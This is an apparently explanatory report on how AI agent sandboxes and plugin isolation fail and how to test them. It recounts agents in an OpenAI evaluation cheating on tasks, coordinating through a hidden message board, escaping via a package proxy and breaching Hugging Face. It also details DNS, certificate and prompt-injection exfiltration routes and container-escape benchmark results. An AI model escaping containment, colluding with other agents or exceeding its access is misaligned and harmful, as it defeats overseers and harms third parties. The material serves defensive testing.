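According to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*, the security company Cymulate had described a similar method earlier in 2026. Pillar's contribution was to find the same weakness in products from three vendors. The study can't show how common the weakness is, because Cohen and colleagues list only the attacks that worked. Pillar also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells a product that monitors the step at which a trusted program picks up an agent's file. But the vendors fixed five of the seven findings, which leaves little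 doubt that those paths were real.

Google gave both Antigravity findings a lower severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would need to deceive the developer, or the developer would have to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites the news site Neowin, adds that Google did not patch either one. Pillar counters that trusting a poisoned repository is the everyday risk that coding agents create.

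Google's rating may be reasonable for deciding which bugs to fix first, since a severity rating combines the likelihood of an attack with the damage. It is much less useful for judging whether the sandbox works. An isolation claim assumes that hostile code or a misled agent is already inside, so the difficulty of getting it there shouldn't count as evidence of isolation.

### The package proxy in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

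A service shared by many sandboxes can connect them to one another as well as to the outside. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating in sandboxes got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got out mainly through a service they had permission to use.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards in its products so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, so the agents installed software packages through a package proxy, a server that fetches packages from public collections and passes them on. OpenAI's proxy was its own installation of JFrog's Artifactory. The sandboxes could contact the proxy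 and the proxy could contact the internet, so the graph had a path of two permitted steps from every sandbox to the outside. Only the proxy's rules limited what could pass along that path.

#### From a stray file to an attack

The problem began during training, well before the evaluation. According to OpenAI, agents wrote the first known file to the proxy on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent had a task that depended on online documents it couldn't open. It tried to make the proxy fetch them and failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent asked in a note on the proxy whether anyone had a file that its task lacked. Other agents started to find such notes the next day, and over time the notes became a message board.

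The board required no software flaw, because OpenAI had given many runs the same proxy credential, which allowed both reading and writing. Each agent was in its own container, but all of them could write to the same place and read what the others had written.

The agents then found flaws too, and by 26 May they had made the proxy fetch outside addresses for them, partly with information from the board. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run turned the shared credential into an administrator's credential. They installed extensions that ran commands on the proxy, and their heavy traffic disabled it late on 4 July. OpenAI took the proxy offline and rebuilt it. The company also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

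Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again. Later that day, they started a second message board on the rebuilt proxy and wrote their messages as folder names instead of in files. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went out through the proxy.

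On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the company's production workers (the programs that process datasets) and download four private code repositories. One of these attacks closely resembles the attack with Ana's spreadsheet. An agent uploaded a dataset that referred to files on the machine that would process it, and Hugging Face's server opened those files and returned their contents, including credentials.

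METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the board between 7 and 13 July. They mainly used it to help one another cheat on the evaluation, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

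The evaluation encouraged the agents to look for a way out. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. An agent that can't finish its task by permitted means has more reason to explore its surroundings, so a test with only easy tasks may give too favourable a picture.

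#### The signals that people missed

Well before the attack, OpenAI had evidence that its sandboxes were leaking. In late May, an internal team saw that an agent was using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the proxy as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had administrator-level control of the proxy. The leaders of incident response didn't know about the board or didn't see its significance, and the evaluations restarted two days later.

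Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

A message from one sandbox had appeared in another, and a sandbox without internet access had reached the internet. Either observation would have counted as a failed isolation test if somebody had made it during a test. The July responders treated the problem largely as a compromised server, which OpenAI could fix by rebuilding it. If OpenAI had written down the claim that runs can't communicate with each other, the responders could have compared the message board with that claim.

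#### What a test of the proxy had to check

A test that treated the proxy as part of the boundary would have needed at least five checks:

1. Can two sandboxes exchange data through the proxy? One sandbox writes a canary wherever the proxy accepts it, and the other looks for it.
2. Does the proxy fetch addresses that the sandbox chooses? The testers run a listener outside and watch for connections from the proxy, since the sandbox itself will never appear in the listener's log.
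3. What does the credential permit? If the runs only need to download packages, every attempt to write should fail.
4. Can one sandbox change what another downloads? The testers request a package from a second sandbox before and after the attack and compare the two copies.
5. What could the proxy contact if somebody had taken it over?

The fourth check corresponds to another attack in the incident. From 9 July, an agent made the proxy store a container image of the agent's choice under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used it.

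The first and third checks use two sandboxes and a random string, and would have revealed the original message board. A search for canaries in files would have missed the second board, because its messages were in folder names. The two-run comparison is better here because the testers don't need to guess where a message might be. They vary what the first sandbox does and compare everything the second one gets from the proxy, including folder lists.

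The second and fourth checks are less reliable. The agents succeeded by using flaws unknown at the time, which a tester could easily have missed. On 6 July, after the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the proxy failed, but the agents were on the internet less than two days later. A tester who repeated the old probes that day might well have reported that the leak was closed.

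In the fifth check, the testers log in to the proxy as its administrator and try to reach their listener, so they don't need to find a flaw first. If they succeed, the sandboxes lack internet access only as long as nobody finds an exploitable flaw in the proxy. A firewall that let the proxy contact only a few package collections would have made any such flaw much less useful.

JFrog has released fixes for all its customers. But in September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) noted reports that attackers were exploiting another Artifactory vulnerability. OpenAI has removed the proxy from the affected research environment and is introducing regular automated tests of such environments.

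### Name lookups in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Almost every sandbox uses a shared name server, which usually passes a lookup on to the server responsible for the name. An attacker who owns the name can therefore receive data in the lookup and send data back in the answer.

BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found this path in the code interpreter of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running AI agents. AWS had advertised the interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode as "complete isolation with no external access". The researchers ran a command in the sandbox that tried to reach their own server. The command appeared to fail, but their log outside the sandbox recorded the lookup. They later used lookups and the answers to them as a two-way channel to send commands to the interpreter and get files out. Each lookup carried up to 60 characters of encoded output,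 or 45 bytes, so a 100-kilobyte customer list would take roughly 2,200 lookups.

The interpreter ran in a microVM, and the channel did not break the microVM's separation from the host. BeyondTrust praised AWS for the strength of that separation. The interpreter's read access determined what the attacker could send out, and that access was often broad. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit gave read access to all of a customer's storage buckets and stored secrets.

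BeyondTrust reported the leak to AWS on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it within days. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November. In December, it told the researchers that it would change the documentation instead, although it scored the severity at 7.5 out of 10. BeyondTrust published the finding in March 2026 with a statement from AWS that the service was operating as expected. AWS said that Sandbox mode allowed access to Amazon's S3 storage, which needs name lookups, and that customers who wanted complete isolation could use another mode. AWS nevertheless closed the channel on 15 April 2026. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also reported it.

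AWS was right that the sandbox needed lookups to reach the storage service, but it needed to look up only Amazon's names and could look up any name on the internet. Changing the documentation corrected the isolation claim but didn't protect customers who had chosen the mode because of the original wording, many of whom probably never read the new version.

The personal site haitmg.pl describes a simple way to test such settings. The author ran the same script in all three of the interpreter's network modes. The script tried name lookups, direct connections, calls to AWS services and access to the service that gives a machine its credentials. One of the three modes allows full internet access, so it can serve as the positive control.

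### Approved servers and key injectors

The path out of a sandbox can also go through a server that the firm has approved. Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code, lets customers restrict a sandbox to a list of approved destinations. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reported in October that the security start-up AIR had found a way around the list. Code in the sandbox sends an approved server a specially made digital certificate. To check the certificate, the server contacts an address that the attacker controls, and data travels with that request. The sandbox itself connects only to the approved server, so its filter allows the connection.

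AIR told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to patch the flaw. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but couldn't rule it out.

Vercel already understood the general problem. Two months earlier, in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* on the company's site, Tuttle (2026) had explained that the practical boundary includes name lookups, proxies and every permitted destination. According to the same post, the filter reads the requested server's name at the start of an encrypted connection, checks it against the list, and normally passes the rest through without decrypting it. Vercel also offered a $1 million reward pool for breaking the sandbox in a public challenge that closed on 1 September. AIR believed the flaw had existed for a long time, so it was probably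 there throughout the challenge.

A filter of this kind can limit which servers the sandbox contacts, but not what those servers do next. For some destinations, Vercel can decrypt the traffic and open a new connection. This would probably keep a hostile certificate from reaching the approved server, though Vercel's own program would then have to handle the certificate safely. The other option is to approve only servers that don't contact addresses supplied by strangers, which is hard to confirm for a server someone else runs.

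Tuttle also recommends keeping credentials outside the sandbox, as the four-call design does. A trusted program on the host adds the key to requests after they leave the sandbox, which makes that program part of the boundary. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes a flaw in this kind of arrangement in Docker Sandboxes, a tool for isolating coding agents. Developers approved a kit of add-ons together with the addresses that could receive their keys, but the software didn't check those addresses again on later runs. A malicious update could therefore name a new address, and Docker would send the developer's key there without another prompt. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, and Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026.

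The sandbox would have passed a test that only searched it for keys, because the key was never there. To detect the leak, the testers would have had to approve a kit with a canary key, change the address in an update, and check whether a listener at the new address received the key. Docker's security logs wouldn't have helped, since they didn't show that the software had added a key to the request.

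### Following each output to its readers

Cohen and colleagues recommend asking what an agent can write, which programs read it, and which of those run code outside the agent's restrictions. Documentation answers part of this, but engineers will find more of these programs by observing the system. Engineers at Ana's firm put a different canary in each of the plugin's outputs: the spreadsheet's cells, file name and list of authors, and the arguments of every host call. They let the firm's systems run for a full day and night while the file server records which programs open the spreadsheet. The next morning, they search the PDFs, backups, logs and the accountant's mailbox. If they find a canary in an unexpected place or a program that nobody had listed, the graph is missing an arrow.

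A random string shows where data goes. To test whether a program that reads the data will also act on it, the engineers need harmless triggers. One is a reference in the spreadsheet to a test file in Ben's folder that contains a second canary. If that second canary appears in Ana's PDF, the converter follows references with its own access. Another trigger is the address of the engineers' listener, in case a reader fetches links. For a coding agent, the trigger could be a settings file that makes the host create an empty marker file if it runs the settings.

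Each trigger needs a positive control, so the engineers open the spreadsheet in a program known to follow references and confirm that the canary appears. They also have to make the programs that read the plugin's files do their usual work. An editor extension may run only when a developer opens the project, and the converter runs only at night, so a test that stops when the plugin's session ends would miss both.

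### Assuming that a permitted service is hostile

The engineers then repeat the tests, each time assuming that an attacker has taken over one of the permitted services. They replace that service with their own program, which has the same account, network position and access rights, and which cooperates with a probe inside the sandbox. This means they don't have to find a flaw in the real service, which might take weeks and would show only that that flaw existed.

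With the billing service, the damage from such a takeover is limited. The contract for checking a payment allows four replies: "paid", "unpaid", "not found" or a handle. If the host creates the handles, a hostile billing service can pass the plugin at most two bits per reply, plus whatever it conveys by timing. The engineers should also have the service send malformed replies, because the host reads replies outside the sandbox.

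Claim A fails for the converter because the replacement program can read Ben's folder and write to Ana's. It copies Ben's invoices into Ana's folder, where the plugin reads them. This result does not depend on how well the real converter is written. The repair is to run a separate converter for each user, with access only to that user's folder and no network connection. An attacker who takes over Ana's converter then gets only what was already in her folder.

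No claim holds if the engineers assume that everything is hostile. For example, all the claims fail if an attacker controls the host. The firm therefore has to trust some programs. For each claim, the tests produce a list of the programs that could break it, which is the list that Lampson's workable version of confinement requires. The engineers can then try to shorten the list or reduce the access of the programs on it. It makes sense to start with services that many sandboxes share and that have more access than the sandboxes do. OpenAI's package proxy was one such service.

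The graph will still be incomplete. Ana might install an extension next month that reads every file in her folder, and a server run by another company may have readers that the firm can't observe. Limiting the readers is therefore more reliable than listing them. The host could save the plugin's reports in a folder that no automatic program reads, and Ana could move a report to her own folder after looking at it. The converter could then read the report, so the engineers should still separate the converters.

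This is harder for coding agents because the agent and the developer's tools need to work on the same files. Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can trigger automatic actions, recording whether the user or the agent wrote each file, and running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. The last measure seems the most dependable, since approval only helps if the developer can tell what the file will do.

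## How one plugin can affect another through the language model

The invoice and calendar plugins at Ana's firm run in separate microVMs and share no files, memory or network connection. Suppose they have passed every test so far. The language model in Ana's assistant still reads text from both. The invoice plugin could return "paid", followed by a sentence telling the model to look up Ana's appointments and include them in its next invoice request. If the model follows that instruction, it calls the calendar plugin and then the invoice plugin, both of which Ana allows it to use. The invoice plugin's author then knows whom Ana is meeting.

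This is indirect prompt injection that targets a second plugin. The author can put the instruction in a reply, which the model reads only after it calls the plugin, or in the tool's description, which the host gives the model before Ana asks anything. The author also chooses the tool's arguments and can add a free-text field for the model to fill with whatever it has read.

Claims B and D exclude influence through the model, so the engineers need two more:

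- Claim E: nothing that the invoice plugin writes changes the calendar calls that the model makes for Ana, except that it may supply a due date when she asks for a reminder.
- Claim F: the invoice plugin does not receive the contents of Ana's appointments.

Claim E is a form of noninterference, which here means that changes to the plugin's text should not affect the calendar calls. The configuration field of both claims has to list the model, its standing instructions and every other plugin in the session.

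The MCP design doesn't settle either claim, because the host that has to keep servers apart also combines their context, as Model Context Protocol explains. The design principles state an isolation boundary between servers, but each host still has to work out how to stop one server's text from influencing calls to another. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the specification defines no such boundaries.

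### What the first ChatGPT plugins could do to each other

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner studied this problem in the original ChatGPT plugins in *LLM Platform Security* (2023). They listed the attacks that users, plugins and the platform could carry out against one another, then compared the list with 268 plugins in OpenAI's store in June 2023. They read the plugins' descriptions and API specifications by hand, and installed and tried out any plugin that looked capable of an attack. They revised the list when they found a new kind of attack or when a listed one turned out to be infeasible.

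Iqbal and colleagues' framework groups attacks by who attacks whom and what the attacker wants. Among attacks on users, for example, 35 plugins could collect excessive data and six could take over a session with the platform. Among attacks between plugins, 12 could capture requests meant for another plugin, 14 could capture all requests on some topic, and two could influence what another plugin was asked to do. These are counts of plugins with a risky capability, and they stress that a bug or a badly defined interface may have caused it.

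One plugin, for writing Amazon product descriptions, included an instruction for ChatGPT always to reply in English. When a user who had enabled the plugin but never used it asked a question in Urdu, ChatGPT answered in English. In another test, a user with two shopping plugins asked for one of them by name, and ChatGPT sent the request to the other.

These plugins already ran on separate machines, their developers' own servers, but this did not prevent the interference. OpenAI told the researchers that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed and recommended running each plugin in its own sandbox, with a defined protocol for sharing information between sandboxes.

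### IsolateGPT: a separate model for each app

All three researchers then helped to build such a system. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, give each plugin, which they call an app, its own instance of the language model and its own memory. The app, model and memory together form a "spoke", and a central "hub" connects the spokes. If Ana asked for a calendar reminder about invoice 114, the system would work roughly as follows:

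1. The hub receives the question. Its planner, a language model, chooses the apps that the task needs from their descriptions.
2. The hub starts a spoke for the invoice app and passes it the question, along with any stored data that it needs and Ana agrees to share.
3. The invoice spoke's model finds that it needs a calendar function and asks the hub for one. The hub replies with the format that a request must follow.
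4. The hub compares the request with its own plan. It shows the request to Ana, with a warning if the plan didn't include it.
5. If Ana agrees, the hub forwards the request to the calendar spoke. The reply comes back the same way and also needs her permission.

The programs that pass these messages contain no language model, so injected instructions can't change what they do. The invoice app's text reaches only the model in its own spoke, unless a message gets through the hub.

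Wu and colleagues tested the design with 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to take control of each other, steal each other's data or steal data from the system. In a version without isolation, running on GPT-4, 20.2 per cent succeeded. With isolation, 7.6 per cent reached a permission dialog, and every dialog contained a warning. Whether those attacks succeed depends on what the user clicks, so 7.6 per cent isn't an attack success rate. Isolation doesn't account for all of the remaining 92.4 per cent, because the model often didn't follow the malicious instruction anyway.

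Isolation added less than 30 per cent to the time taken for 75.73 per cent of the test queries. But 42 of the 103 queries needed no app, and those that needed several took 65.3 seconds on average, compared with 30.3 without isolation. The timings also leave out the time a user would take to decide on permissions, because the test system granted them all automatically. In a sample of the queries, running the system with isolation cost 1.85 times as much as running it without.

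### Attacks on the hub

The hub also contains language models, and Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, found three ways to influence them. They used Wu and colleagues' example, in which a user compares fares from two ride-hailing apps, Metro Hail and the malicious Quick Ride.

In the original test, Quick Ride failed to add $10 to the fare of its competitor, Metro Hail. Li and colleagues then made Quick Ride return text for its own model to repeat word for word. The repeated text reached the hub's model, which then reported an inflated fare for Metro Hail. In a second attack, a false warning in one app's output made the hub stop before it called the other app. The third attack used only Quick Ride's description, which contained an instruction for the planner to leave out Metro Hail. The user saw a single fare, with no sign that another had been available.

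ACE, their alternative, writes the plan before any model in the system reads anything from an app. The planner receives only the user's question and writes a short program with placeholders such as "load document" and "summarise text". A separate step matches each placeholder to an installed app and assesses each app separately, so that one app's description can't cause another to be rejected. The system then checks the finished program against rules about which data may go where, and runs it without letting app output change the plan. ACE stopped all three attacks and every attack in a standard benchmark of injected instructions.

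A fixed plan limits the order of calls and where data goes, but it doesn't ensure that the data is correct. If the plan is to read the due date of invoice 114 and create a reminder for that day, a hostile invoice plugin can still supply the wrong date. Claim E allows for this, and the worst result is a reminder on the wrong day.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a less drastic defence against hostile descriptions. When a proposed call fails a validation check, the system puts the selected tool in a suspect group and plans again, keeping the descriptions of suspect tools apart from the rest. It can treat a whole MCP server the same way. This keeps more of the usual flexibility, but the system separates a tool only after a call has failed the check.

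### AgentSandbox and newer measurements

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested another separated design, AgentSandbox. A long-lived agent keeps the user's personal data and never communicates with outside services. For each task, it creates a temporary agent and gives it only the data the task needs. The system deletes the temporary agent after the task. Filters check what passes between the two agents and between the temporary agent and outside services.

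They used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The attack was a message in a tool's output that told the agent to do something harmful before its real task. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the agent completed tasks without an attack, how often it completed them correctly under attack, and how often the attacker succeeded. These are averages over the four groups of tasks, with GPT-4o as the model:

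| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Stop at any suspected injection | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| Remove tools the task doesn't need | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

The paper's text gives 58.84 per cent as the undefended attack success rate, but in its table that figure is the average for tasks completed under attack. AgentSandbox only slightly reduced the agent's ability to do useful work, whereas stopping whenever something looked suspicious made the agent nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. The main comparison used one style of attack, and an attacker who knew about the filters might do better.

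The problem persists in newer models. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents...* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the researchers' earlier work to models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. They ran 800 attacks on eight models in eight host programs. In the coding agent OpenCode, instructions hidden in tool output succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 90 per cent of cases and against GLM-5.2 in 5 per cent. When the instructions were in a tool's description, the success rate against GLM-5.2 rose to 36.5 per cent. The comparison is somewhat biased against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the researchers used it and two other models to develop the attacks. When they tuned the wording against GLM-5.2 without changing the attacker's goal, the success rates against it also rose substantially.

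The host also affected the results, with GLM-5.2's rate for instructions in tool output ranging from 0.5 to 18 per cent across the eight host programs. A model's score in one host is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another, and Ana's firm has to test its own combination of model and host. It should test with every plugin installed, because Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of servers grew. Attacks from one hostile server succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time when it was the only server and 78.3 per cent when it was one of five, though the models in that study are now old.

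### Matched runs with a planted instruction

To test claims E and F, the engineers repeatedly ask the assistant whether the customer has paid invoice 114. In half the runs, a stand-in for the invoice plugin returns the plugin's usual text plus a harmless sentence. In the other half, a planted instruction of about the same length replaces the harmless sentence. The engineers restore the same starting state before each run, and they alternate the two kinds of run in case the model's provider changes something during the day.

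Each run has a new canary in the title of one of Ana's appointments. If the canary appears in a request to the invoice plugin, claim F has failed. Searching for the canary would miss a paraphrase, so the engineers also need to compare some pairs of runs with different appointments.

The testers repeat the whole test with the instruction in the tool's description. When the instruction is in a reply, the model receives it only if it calls the invoice plugin, so the testers count any run without that call as indeterminate.

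One run of each kind would be weak evidence, because a model can ignore an instruction once and follow it the next time. *MCPShield* (2026) tested a defence against 76 malicious MCP servers and reported results over up to five repeated attempts. The defence stopped 95.3 per cent of attacks on average, compared with 10.05 per cent for undefended agents, and its rate stayed high over the repeats. Five attempts can show that a defence is unstable, but Ana's engineers want to measure a rate that may be only a few per cent, so they make 200 runs of each kind and report the rates with confidence limits.

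The results might look like this. The question about invoice 114 requires no calendar call, so every calendar call counts as forbidden. An invoice request that contains anything except the invoice number also counts as forbidden. In the last column, the host enforces both rules.

| Outcome in 200 runs | Harmless sentence | Planted instruction | Planted instruction, host enforces rules |
|---|---|---|---|
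| Model requests a forbidden call | 2 | 34 | 35 |
| Host carries out a forbidden call | 2 | 34 | 0 |
| Canary reaches the invoice plugin | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Ana gets the right answer | 188 | 171 | 169 |

The harmless runs are needed because models sometimes make unnecessary calls without any prompting, as happened twice here. Comparing the first two rows separates the model's behaviour from the host's, and the difference between them in the last column is the host's effect. In the middle column, 13 runs contained a forbidden call but no leak, which still violates claim E. The model may have looked up the appointments without passing them on.

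Without the last row, a broken assistant could appear secure. In several of the hosts that Fu and colleagues tested, attacks hidden in skill code never succeeded against Mistral-Small-3.2, a small model, but it also completed none of the tasks. Looking only at completed work can hide successful attacks. Under attack through tool output in OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro met 85.5 per cent of the task requirements, but only 6.6 per cent when Fu and colleagues gave no credit for runs in which the attack had succeeded.

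The engineers should take these counts from records kept throughout each run at the host and both stand-in servers. Fu and colleagues scored one set of attacks in three ways. They counted 93.8 per cent as successful when they observed the environment throughout the run, 73.9 per cent when they looked only at its final state and the log of tool calls, and 47 per cent when they used the log alone. The figures fell because some attacks had deleted their traces and others had never appeared in the log.

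### Whether this is a test of isolation

Engineers who build sandboxes may object that these runs measure resistance to prompt injection rather than isolation. Neither microVM let anything through that it should have stopped, and if a model update halved the number of leaks, the sandboxes would be no better than before. Security practice often makes the same distinction. Rashidi describes the rules of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest whose targets included coding agents. An entry had to exploit a vulnerability in the agent, and manipulating the model's output didn't count unless the attack crossed a security boundary. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark for MCP agents, also separates attacks that the model could have resisted from those that were invisible to it, such as a server that reports success while secretly opening a connection for an attacker.

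The objection is right about where the fault lies. Leaks through the model and leaks through the kernel need different repairs, so the engineers should report them separately. But claim F is about what information reaches the invoice plugin, and the plugin's author gets the same appointments by either route. A policy that forbids one plugin to influence another covers every route it doesn't explicitly exclude. The firm may exclude the model, as it did in claim B, but then it must mention the exception when it tells Ana that the plugins are isolated from each other.

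The firm can also have the host refuse forbidden calls, rather than rely on the model not to request them. This limit is much easier to test, because the engineers can replace the model with a short script that makes the forbidden call every time. In the example, the real model attempted a forbidden call in only 35 of 200 runs, so the other 165 didn't test whether the host would refuse one. With the script, every run does, and if the host's rule is deterministic, a few runs of each kind of call are enough. The engineers can list the calls and the kinds of argument, whereas they could never list all the sentences that might lead a model to make a forbidden call. The result also still holds if the model changes, as long as the host's code and settings stay the same.

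Instructing the model to act safely is a much weaker measure. When Maloyan and Namiot added an instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, the success rate of attacks across servers fell only from 61.3 to 47.2 per cent. Nor can a model stop an attack that is hidden from it. GLM-5.2 rejected most instructions in tool output, but when Fu and colleagues hid malicious code inside a tool, the attack succeeded in every OpenCode run, and only the sandbox around that tool could have contained it.

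Strict limits have a cost, because people install several plugins in order to use them together. Maloyan and Namiot compared three settings:

| Data flow between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Approval is a compromise, but its protection depends on Ana reading the dialogs. If she asks about one invoice, the host can leave the calendar out of the session without losing anything. If she asks for a reminder, the host can let a date through and block free text.

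The 8.7 per cent in the last row also needs an explanation. If the host forbade every flow between servers, no attack that depends on such a flow should have succeeded. Either some calls got past the rule or the count included other kinds of attack, and testing with a scripted model would be a quick way to find out which.

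## How hard the test must try, and what a run without escapes shows

The engineers' fourth premise is that they tried as hard to break out of the sandbox as a real attacker would. Their three probes would hardly match the effort of a criminal or an AI agent. An attacker's strength depends on what it knows about the sandbox, what access it starts with, how skilled it is, and how much time and money it can spend. To judge the premise, the engineers need to know how much these factors affect a test's result.

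### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents can break out of containers. Researchers from the University of Oxford and UK AISI built a benchmark for this called SandboxEscapeBench. It runs each container inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine. A file in the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a secret string called the flag. The agent gets a command line in the container, usually with administrator rights, and instructions to escape and read the flag. It isn't told what is wrong with the container. A run counts as an escape only if the agent submits the exact string.

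The researchers deliberately put a known weakness in the container setup for each of the 18 tasks. Four are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight in the container's runtime or settings, and six in the kernel or its settings. An expert rated the tasks from level 1, an obvious misconfiguration that a professional could exploit in under ten minutes, to level 5, which would take one to two hours. Two more experts rated them independently, and no two ratings of a task differed by more than two levels. Each task has a reference solution, which serves as a positive control.

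Nine models made five attempts at each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). GPT-5 succeeded in 50 per cent of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent. According to the paper's text, neither succeeded at levels 4 and 5. Soon afterwards, the researchers tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on every task. The detailed results, which differ slightly from the text, are as follows:

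| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 100 million |
| Level 1 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Level 3 | 41% | 0% | 41% | 86% |
| Level 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Level 5 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 87% |

The 14 per cent for Opus 4.5 comes from two successful runs on a single task.

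Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. A firm that tested its sandbox between those dates might have concluded that agents couldn't exploit the hardest weaknesses, and that conclusion would have been wrong within months. Mythos Preview also had 40 times the budget, so better models explain only part of the change.

In a summary of the benchmark's early results, UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful breakout used a vulnerability that was already public. For Ana's firm, the results mean that if somebody leaves a known opening in a container, a capable agent that looks for one will probably find it. They don't show that a correctly configured and fully patched container fails.

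### What a larger budget buys

In the original tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost around a dollar. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandbox products, cites a similar result from UK AISI for attacks on a corporate network. The best run there completed 22 of 32 steps with 100 million tokens, and the researchers saw no sign that larger budgets had stopped helping.

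This trend is an average over many weaknesses, and a single weakness can behave quite differently. In some of the benchmark's tasks, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the agent had to do a minimum amount of work. If the engineers stop every run before that point, a hundred attempts may be no better than one. In other tasks, some short runs succeeded and other runs needed much longer, so many short attempts could work well. Ana's engineers don't know which kind of weakness their sandbox might have, so they should make a few very long attempts as well as many short ones.

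A large budget can also pay for finding unknown weaknesses. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that one run of an automated system had confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that could let an ordinary program gain more privileges. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,300 per flaw, and the system also generated patches. Such a flaw doesn't necessarily let a program escape its container, but containers on a machine share its kernel. A firm that relies on containers alone should therefore assume that a well-funded attacker may know of a kernel flaw that nobody else does.

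Inside knowledge helps a testing agent achieve more with the same token budget. Marchand and colleagues repeated their tests with hints describing the weakness. At budgets below 100,000 tokens, the hints greatly helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. At larger budgets, they roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Ana's engineers can give their agent the host's source code, the sandbox settings and a list of outdated components with almost no effort. The attacker in claim A, the plugin's author, could probably learn much of this anyway by installing the same host.

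### Escapes by the wrong route

While developing the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended ways to get the flag. Two used default login details for the virtual machine, and the other two used a different kernel flaw from the one the task was about. The researchers closed these routes and read the records of successful runs to look for others.

They had to do this because an agent that gets the flag by an easier route hasn't shown the ability the task is supposed to measure. In a test of a real sandbox, an unintended escape is the most useful result, because it reveals a route the designers overlooked. Ana's engineers should count every escape, whatever the route, and use the records to find out what happened.

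### Clean runs in which the agent stopped trying

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but succeeded in only 27 per cent of its attempts, partly because it often stopped using its tools before the budget ran out. This happened in 92.3 per cent of the failures that the researchers examined, which is probably 12 of 13, since they examined one run per task. The proportion was 80 per cent for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and zero for Opus 4.5.

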